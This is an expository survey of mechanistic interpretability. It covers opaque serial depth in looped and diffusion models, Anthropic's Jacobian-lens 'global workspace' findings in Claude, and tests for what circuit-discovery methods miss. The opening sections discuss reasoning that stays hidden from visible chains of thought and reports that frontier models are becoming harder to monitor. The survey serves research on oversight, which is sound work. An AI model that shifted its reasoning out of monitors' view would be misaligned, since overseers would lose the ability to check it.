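An ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens also runs its layers 50,000 times in total, but a chain of reasoning that long has to pass through the text. The last row corresponds to a design that *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposed in September. This model passes its final hidden state from each token to the next, so a line of reasoning could continue for the whole answer without appearing in the text. Zhang notes that any gains in reasoning have not yet been shown.

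*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) turns the idea into a more specific measure and presents it as a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. The measure gives an upper limit on hidden reasoning but doesn't show how much occurs. A more capable model can also do more within the same limit. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

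According to 机器之心, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the reports about Astra by saying that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is no more than twice as deep as in GPT-4. Reusing layers doesn't have to make a model deep, since four loops through 12 layers are no deeper than one pass through 48. In the translated article, Raschka argues that Astra writes shorter chains of thought because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs less backtracking. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that loops are the cause.

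### DiffusionGemma

A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on which of its internal states people can read. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a "canvas" of random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, instead of writing one token at a time. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the likely tokens. The model's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can read these vectors, but only 1.1 times as large if people can.

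Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the vectors' information about tokens with a probability above 3 percent and flattening the rest. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85 percent of the tokens they kept were guesses at the final text (the right token, a nearby one or a word with a similar meaning). The lower figure is therefore closer to the truth for DiffusionGemma. It might not be for other models, because DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors towards real tokens.

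They also tested how well another AI model could work out facts about DiffusionGemma's reasoning from its finished text. The results were similar to those for Gemma 4.

Reading each round is easier than working out how the model gets from one to the next, because every token can change in response to every other. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to put the answer before the reasoning. It first wrote 9, filled in more of the reasoning later in the text, and then corrected the answer to 8.

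In another test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes succeeded by writing the 3, using it to calculate the later numbers, and then replacing it with "Gold". That 3 doesn't appear in the finished text, so tracing the calculation requires the intermediate canvases.

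## What did a search guided by global workspace theory find?

The studies of looped language models mostly used tools designed for feedforward networks. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic did nearly the reverse. They started from a theory of the brain in which loops are essential and used it to decide what to look for in ordinary feedforward transformers.

### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialized processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Their outputs compete for a place in a shared workspace with very limited capacity. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the workspace holds the winning content briefly and broadcasts it to all the processors, including those for memory, language and action. A person can then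 talk about that content or use it for a new task. Processing that never reaches the workspace, such as keeping our balance, stays unconscious.

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons, which Dehaene and Naccache summarize in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Neurons with long-range connections carry the broadcast, and loops between distant brain areas sustain it. Content enters through "ignition", in which activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. Otherwise, the activity dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold can produce either outcome.

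A transformer has no built-in specialized modules and no loops within a forward pass. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reasoned that a shared format would still be useful, because a model could write an intermediate result once and many later parts could read it. Neuroscientists often test for conscious access by asking people to report what they perceive, so the team looked for activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, immediately or later. They then tested whether these activations had the other properties of a workspace.

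### How the Jacobian lens works

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no labelled examples. For each layer *n*, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and choose a token position *t*.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at that layer and position would change each number in the final stream, both at *t* and at every later position *t′*. This table of slopes is a Jacobian.
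3. Average the tables over all the positions and over 1,000 texts to get a single matrix, Jₙ.
4. Multiply an activation by Jₙ, then apply the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix *W*.

In symbols,

Jₙ = average of ∂(final stream at t′) / ∂(stream at layer n, position t), for t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens at layer n = LayerNorm(Jₙhₙ) W

If Jₙ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. The tuned lens, which researchers fit to match the model's final output, can give very different results.

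Suppose the stream holds two numbers, the scores for "spider" and "8". At a middle layer it is (1, 0), and the later layers add 2 to the second number whenever the first is above 0.5. The final stream is (1, 2), so the model outputs "8". A tuned lens is trained to map such activations to the model's final output, so it also gives "8". The Jacobian lens measures only the effect of tiny changes. Raising the first number from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change what the later layers add, so the lens leaves the stream at (1, 0) and gives "spider".

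Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens did tend to skip ahead to the output in this way. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers a similar explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Flat spots made attribution patching miss real causes, but here they stop the lens from performing the later layers' computation itself.

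The lens also gives every token its own vector at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes this vector as the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so combinations of the vectors may be able to produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding a few of the vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights.

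The J-space depends on how many vectors can be combined. With three vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, combinations of two can reach every point on the plane, but if only one vector is allowed, the J-space is only three rays. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the other part is the activation minus that point.

### Swapping concepts

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model then answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70 percent of trials on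 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

One swap can also affect several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected beforehand, especially numbers. Either the model handles these concepts in some other way or the lens has the wrong vectors for them.

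One experiment used Spanish passages that never named the language. The team replaced "Spanish" with "French" and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
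| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens output during every kind of task, but the model depended on the corresponding vector only when naming the language or reasoning about it. The model must use some other representation to keep writing in Spanish. An analyst who tested the vector only on text continuation would have concluded that it had no effect.

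Some information enters the J-space only when a task requires it. When the model continues text that has a fixed line width, it breaks lines at about the right place, but the lens shows no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties has no effect. When someone asks how long a line is, numbers appear in the lens, and the same swap changes the model's answer from 46 to 65.

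### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was likely to output next, so that the damage wouldn't come simply from blocking the answer.

The strongest version reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero. It barely affected how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment or found answers in a passage, but the model summarized, translated and wrote sonnets much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

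Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survived "automatic", but they can't predict in advance whether a new task will survive. If "automatic" only means "doesn't need the J-space", then automatic tasks survive by definition. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because it compares different uses of the same fact.

### A small part with wide connections

The J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations but has a disproportionate effect. For each of many concepts, the team made a vector from the model's activations when it was asked about that concept, then split the vector into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part had only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. But when both parts were scaled to the same size, swapping in another concept's J-space part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared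 with 5 percent when the rest was swapped.

A method that ranks directions by how much of the activation they explain could therefore give a low rank to the part that matters most for these tasks. Existing methods can represent both the J-space and the backup heads in GPT-2, but may score them as unimportant.

J-lens vectors also have unusually strong connections to other parts of the model. In the workspace layers, the next MLP amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in some parts of the network, they have around a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do. Some attention heads copy them from one token position to another. When the team switched off the 1 percent of heads that copied them best, the model's rate of reporting a concept injected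 into its activations fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it.

The J-space behaves like a workspace only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. Within this band, the same concept often stays readable over several positions. The lens's output is mostly noise in earlier layers and little except the next token in later ones.

### What the lens contributes to the result

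The lens can name only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept without a suitable word may not show up at all. The output is also a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without revealing how the model relates them.

This makes the workspace's capacity hard to measure. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many of them are near-synonyms or belong to one topic. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of them at a time across all the layers in the band, and only one or two at any single layer. The workspace could also contain concepts that the lens doesn't detect.

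Averaging favours vectors that have the same effect in every context. If a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the score in every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are both large and consistent. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that positions from which changes spread strongly have more influence on the average. Because it favours consistent effects, the lens is well suited to finding a shared format, but it could miss a part whose role changes with the task, as might happen in a heterarchy.

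*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction chosen by averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so averaging does not guarantee that the share will be small.

Choosing vectors by their effect on future words creates a more serious problem for the evidence about connections. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out in their invited commentary that we should expect the lens to find vectors with large effects inside the model. The finding that these vectors are unusually influential could therefore partly result from how researchers chose them. Gurnee and colleagues found similarly strong amplification for some sparse autoencoder features, but they selected those features by how closely they matched the J-space, so the comparison doesn't remove the problem.

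The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences, and their claims about computation are falsifiable. For example, a vector chosen because it makes the model say "spider" might not have changed the number of legs in its answer.

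The lens's output is noisy in the first third of the model. The early layers may not have a workspace, or the lens may be unable to read it because a single average matrix is a poor substitute for so many later layers. To investigate without the lens, the team replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. They then measured where each layer's activation fell between the activations for the two unmixed names.

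In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country towards the other as the blend changed. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. Something in the model changes where the lens becomes readable, so the start of the band isn't purely an artifact. But the early layers could contain information that the model might report and the lens can't detect.

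### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels with the brain's workspace in what the model can report, how widely it can use the same information, and how it separates deliberate reasoning from routine processing. They also discuss several differences.

In their first draft, they said the study hadn't shown all-or-none entry, and they proposed testing for it with stimuli of varying strength, such as an image at different contrasts. They later added the blended-country result as evidence that the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation. The model's arithmetic also gets moderately worse when it has to hold another concept in mind, which suggests some competition for space. They are still unsure whether these limits resemble the human ones.

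A network can make a sharp choice without a loop. Suppose *x* is one country's share of the blend, and each layer replaces it with 3x² − 2x³. Over five layers, a share of 0.6 grows to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, while a share of 0.4 shrinks to 0.03. The blended-country experiment is therefore evidence of all-or-none choice, but not of the self-sustaining activity that accompanies it in the brain.

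Another difference is that the theory predicts specialized workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space consists of directions across the same units that carry everything else. Someone who looked for a group of workspace neurons in Claude could easily have missed the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache regard the transformer's lack of autonomous recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain, which stays active without any stimulus. They suggest that this lack may be partly made up for by successive layers, which can carry out the steps of a calculation, and by the model's output, since each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. They cite the block-recurrent work on vision transformers to support the point about layers, although that work doesn't establish that trained layers repeat a procedure.

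A transformer's depth can't replace one function of the brain's loops. During ignition, the brain's workspace also strengthens activity in the circuits that first extracted the information. In a transformer, the J-space is a workspace that broadcasts only to later layers, so the early layers that extract information can't receive anything back from it until the model has written a token.

In one test that Dehaene and Naccache inspired, the model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in early workspace layers barely affected naming the country, but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. Removing it in late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. The same concept therefore seems to help with control in the early layers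 and with output in the late ones.

In the other test, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs the model's prediction of the last word when other words come between the two, but not when they are adjacent.

### Is it really a global workspace?

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims. They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what information enters it and what that information affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced, partly because nobody has yet shown how information gets into the J-space. Arithmetic and creative writing, for instance, might instead use different accessible representations, controlled by separate mechanisms.

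The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace in the theory's sense, which connects specialized modules. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules, and without them it is less clear what broadcasting to the whole system would mean.

A system can have all the components of a global workspace without relying on them. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes trained models in which specialized modules compete to fill a small workspace, which broadcasts to every module. Setting the broadcast to zero changed none of the models' outputs. The swaps in Claude are stronger evidence than a diagram of its parts would be, because they show that its answers depend on the contents of the J-space.

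### Independent tests

The core findings have held up in at least one other large model, with exceptions. Nanda and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 short texts. They could use it to read and change intermediate concepts in multilingual tasks. Swaps affected the model's reports less than they did in Claude, and the workspace layers looked more like two or three overlapping bands than a single one.

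On multi-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, since a model can get from France to Paris by adding a fixed "capital city" direction, without a separate step of reasoning. The results for planning rhymes and for arithmetic didn't replicate at all, possibly because of experimental errors or because Qwen is less capable.

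Results on smaller models are mixed. In a single example from *J-Space* (2026), the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, a few layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. But *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and placed it 11,184th in the earliest. Too little text is an unlikely explanation, because fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference, and Gurnee and colleagues report that as few as ten are nearly as good as 1,000. GPT-2 may be too small to have a J-space, or the lens may not suit it.

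### What the theory added

Researchers could have found much of this structure without a new tool. Gurnee and colleagues say the logit lens, which is six years older, also captures much of it, though less reliably in earlier layers. Others had already used the logit lens to find intermediate steps in multi-step questions and to change the model's answers. The theory led the team to ask further questions, such as whether one vector serves many tasks, which tasks don't need it, and whether the rest of the network favours it.

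Researchers could have reached these questions without global workspace theory. Nanda already expected a shared working memory, because a model that reasons in several steps within one forward pass has to store its intermediate results in the residual stream. If many circuits produce and use the same concept, sharing a direction is efficient. Nanda accepts that the theory made useful predictions but warns against reading too much into an analogy made after the results were known.

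The J-space is evidence that a network with a fixed layer order can also have a store that many parts write to and read from. A search for the one part that does each job might miss such a store. Yet the Jacobian lens is a tool for feedforward networks, built from derivatives and a linear map for each layer. Researchers found a different kind of organization mainly by changing what they looked for, while keeping most of the usual assumptions about how to look.

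## How can researchers tell what a method has missed?

The team that found the J-space had a theory that suggested what to look for. More often, researchers have only the mechanism a method returned, with no list of the true mechanisms to check it against. They can still test the result in several ways, but each test catches only some kinds of omission.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour after researchers ablate everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a score for this:

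faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the model's margin for the right answer, first with only the circuit intact, then with every part ablated, and then with nothing ablated. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model.

A circuit is complete if it includes every part of the model that matters for the task. To test this, researchers can ablate the circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. If it can, the circuit is incomplete.

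A circuit with only one branch of an OR gate passes the first test and fails the second. As Chen, Yang and colleagues point out, one branch already gives the gate's full effect, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1. But if researchers ablate that branch, the other branch keeps the output on.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers found circuits in four models for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. They then deleted each circuit's connections and ran the same search on what remained. The second search found almost nothing in any of the models, which is good evidence against a compact backup circuit. It could still have missed a backup spread over many connections, or one that only a different search objective would reveal.

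Faithfulness also depends on what researchers count as outside the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a chosen part, including those the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

More than one circuit might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR.

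The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and required the gates to fit together from layer to layer. The 85 subnetworks had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates. They swapped activations between runs to look for groups of neurons that always behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

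The earlier XOR example can show how two explanations can both fit. Its output was h₁ − 2h₂, which is 1 when at least one input is on but not both. Now add two units, h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₄ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and average the two halves:

output = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

The network still outputs XOR. Each half alone gives ½ when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so if any output above ¼ counts as "yes", each half is a perfect circuit for XOR. The halves use different algorithms, because the second detects "first without second" and "second without first" separately. An explanation of either half is correct for that half but wrong for the whole network. Ablating either half leaves the other working, so a completeness test would show that both explanations are partial.

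Completeness can't settle every such case. Many of the 45,543 interpretations conflict even about a single circuit, because they assign different gates to the same neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms.

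It isn't clear what follows for large models. XOR has only four cases, so many explanations can easily agree on all of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to handle far more cases, but it also has far more parts that could make up a rival explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

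### Several circuits in a language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 with a search that was penalized for reusing connections it had already found. On the name-completion task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the combined total, yet both passed two tests. Each was 100 percent accurate, and when the researchers removed either one, the rest of the model scored about 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names.

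Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model has several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. But if the two circuits were independent, removing one should have left the other working, as in the XOR example. Either the circuits share something essential, or the remaining connections interfere with the second circuit.

Their own results support the idea that two circuits can differ in most of their connections and still share a core that accounts for much of their accuracy. From the connections that many circuits had in common, they extracted a route of three that was 86.7 percent accurate by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model had little effect, but removing any two cut accuracy from 100 to about 31 percent. Searches that excluded all three found no good circuit for the whole task, though they found good ones for each of its two sentence patterns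 separately.

Makou and colleagues reached a similar view by studying how five Pythia models copy a repeated sequence. They extracted 75 circuits using text made of common tokens, rare tokens or a mixture. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with one kind of text generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance.

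To check whether these tests were too weak to detect a difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to recall a memorized pairing. The tests did detect the two mechanisms, so the number of different circuits is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

Overlap can also make two mechanisms look alike. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs overlap even for tasks as unrelated as addition and science questions, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard searches take a set of examples and return one circuit. If a model handles half of the examples one way and half another, such a search cannot report the split.

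Researchers can still search a language model exhaustively if they limit the search to a small group of parts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often made the model give the first step's answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question.

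Across three small models, the full group of 12 neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer. Someone who reported only the first successful subset would have missed the other.

### Random networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5 percent threshold, 10,000 tests on noise would produce about 500 false positives.

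*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result from a version of BERT with random weights. A probe on its activations classified film reviews as positive or negative more accurately than chance, although the network had learned nothing. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so different words still produce different activations.

Sparse autoencoders can give equally misleading results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted them to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. They had one AI model describe each feature, then tested whether a model given that description could tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. For the larger Pythia models, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores.

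The features differed, though. In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few, while in the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. The autoencoders may therefore have found learned features that the scores did not distinguish from simple ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the model. Autoencoders with random constraints scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour.

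Researchers can turn such comparisons into a statistical test by running the same method on the trained network and on B random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests controls that take less compute, such as shuffling the labels or randomizing a single block of the model.

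The right control depends on the claim being tested. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which lowered the margin for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 percent. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons seemed to hold the answer. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any such question, which the comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal.

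Controls like these identify findings that a method would produce even if the mechanism did not exist. To measure what a method misses, researchers need a system whose contents they already know.

### Tests with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider a good result. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

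Running a method a second time on a real model can give a rough idea of what the first run missed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. For one part of Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30 percent of their features.

Researchers can also plant a whole mechanism in a model. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know every step in advance, as they did in the microprocessor study. Mueller and colleagues instead trained a transformer to use a known circuit for the name-completion task, and included it in MIB alongside four ordinary language models.

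MIB tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model to all of it, and measures how far, on average, their faithfulness is from 1. On GPT-2's name-completion task, patching every connection individually did best, with an average distance of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the model with the planted circuit, researchers could check whether a method ranked the true connections above the others. Guessing would score about 0.5, patching scored 0.28, and the best method, which averages slopes over several steps, scored 0.81.

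These scores come from different models, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow. Still, a method that finds highly faithful circuits in one model can rank the true connections worse than chance in another. This may also be because patching tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing several together.

MIB's other half tests whether a method can locate a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Distributed alignment search did best overall, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. But on Llama 3.1 8B, distributed alignment search matched the carrying algorithm in at most 65 percent of tests. Nobody built that algorithm into Llama, so the method may have missed the variable, or Llama may add in some other way.

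*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods improved the search for circuits and that nonlinear maps substantially improved the search for variables. The gain from nonlinear maps needs checking on random networks, because a map of unlimited complexity can match a network to almost any algorithm.

The circuits planted in Tracr models and in MIB are in ordinary transformers, so every connection leads from an earlier layer to a later one. A high score on these circuits doesn't show whether the method would detect a loop or an arrangement with no fixed ranking.

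Researchers could test whether a method can detect loops by applying it to both the earlier toy loop and the stack of layers that produces the same values. To pass, the method would have to identify which system reuses a single part and predict that only this system recovers from a disturbance.

To test whether a method detects redundancy, researchers could plant two ten-connection branches, either of which is enough for the task. A method that found only one branch would score perfectly on faithfulness but recover half of the planted connections, so the test would measure an omission that the faithfulness score does not reflect. For heterarchy, researchers could plant a circuit that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and see which methods wrongly report a ranking.

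A trained network might learn another mechanism besides the planted one, and a correct method could then be scored as wrong for finding it. Makou and colleagues guarded against a related problem by confirming with direct ablations, before the search, that their two rules used different parts of the network.

### Learning the parts from the weights

Circuit searches start from a fixed list of parts, whereas parameter decomposition is designed to learn the parts from the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

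The earlier network that stored *u* and *v* in two neurons shows how this works. We can write the values of its neurons as

(n₁, n₂) = u × (1, 1) + v × (1, −1)

Each term on the right is a piece of the weight matrix that reads one variable and writes to both neurons. We could also split the matrix into one piece per neuron. Both splits add up to the same weights, so the method selects the one that needs fewer pieces per input. When only *u* is active, the split by variable needs one piece and the split by neuron needs two. When *u* and *v* are both 1, the neuron values are (2, 0), and the split by neuron needs only one piece. The pieces the method finds therefore depend on which inputs are common.

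In the first version of parameter decomposition, every component was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that needs less memory and uses small pieces like those above. In 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary at each token. A second network learns to predict which pieces are necessary. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging way to remove the others, fully or partly, and the pieces are adjusted to limit the damage.

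The result had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Keeping only those raised its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training. So the pieces capture much of what the model does but leave out many of its later improvements.

The adversary also directly measures what the list of necessary pieces leaves out. The KL divergence between the model's original output and its output after the removal was 0.83 when the adversary had searched for a damaging removal for 20 steps, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some sets of supposedly unnecessary pieces therefore matter a great deal. The researchers think much more resistance is achievable, but they don't aim for complete resistance because an adversary can exploit tiny effects that would almost never matter in practice.

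In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. Attending to the previous token, for example, was spread over several heads, so a search over whole heads would have divided it up. This is good evidence that the method can find distributed mechanisms that are hard to see when researchers study the usual parts, such as heads.

The evidence for mechanisms that span layers is weaker. Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, and researchers have to group pieces from different matrices afterwards, which they rarely did in this study. Their grouping method also compares pieces only at the same token position, so it could miss a mechanism that does one step at one token and the next step at another.

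The method also assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. If every part contributed to every answer, the method would have nothing to remove and no useful way to split the weights. The method might work well on loops, because a loop uses the same weights each time it runs, but the model in this study was feedforward.

### Rules of inference and the pragmatic reply

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argued that the field has good tools but no general rules for getting from their results to a claim about a mechanism. They start from the caution that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it. They then propose five principles:

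1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and networks, and then reconsider the unit.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. Before a delayed movement, neurons on both sides of the frontal cortex show activity that predicts which way the mouse will move. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the delay. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the researchers couldn't have established by silencing only one side.

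These principles help identify which claim a result supports, but not how much evidence is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more specific, calling for researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. It also recommends reporting all explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one.

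On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique or complete if it helps people predict or control a system. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and note that classical mechanics has rival formulations that make identical predictions. Physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

Partial explanations of a network don't always agree. In the XOR network with two halves, an account of the first half predicts every answer correctly. But anyone who took it for the whole mechanism would wrongly expect the network to fail without that half, so the account isn't enough for someone who wants to switch the behaviour off.

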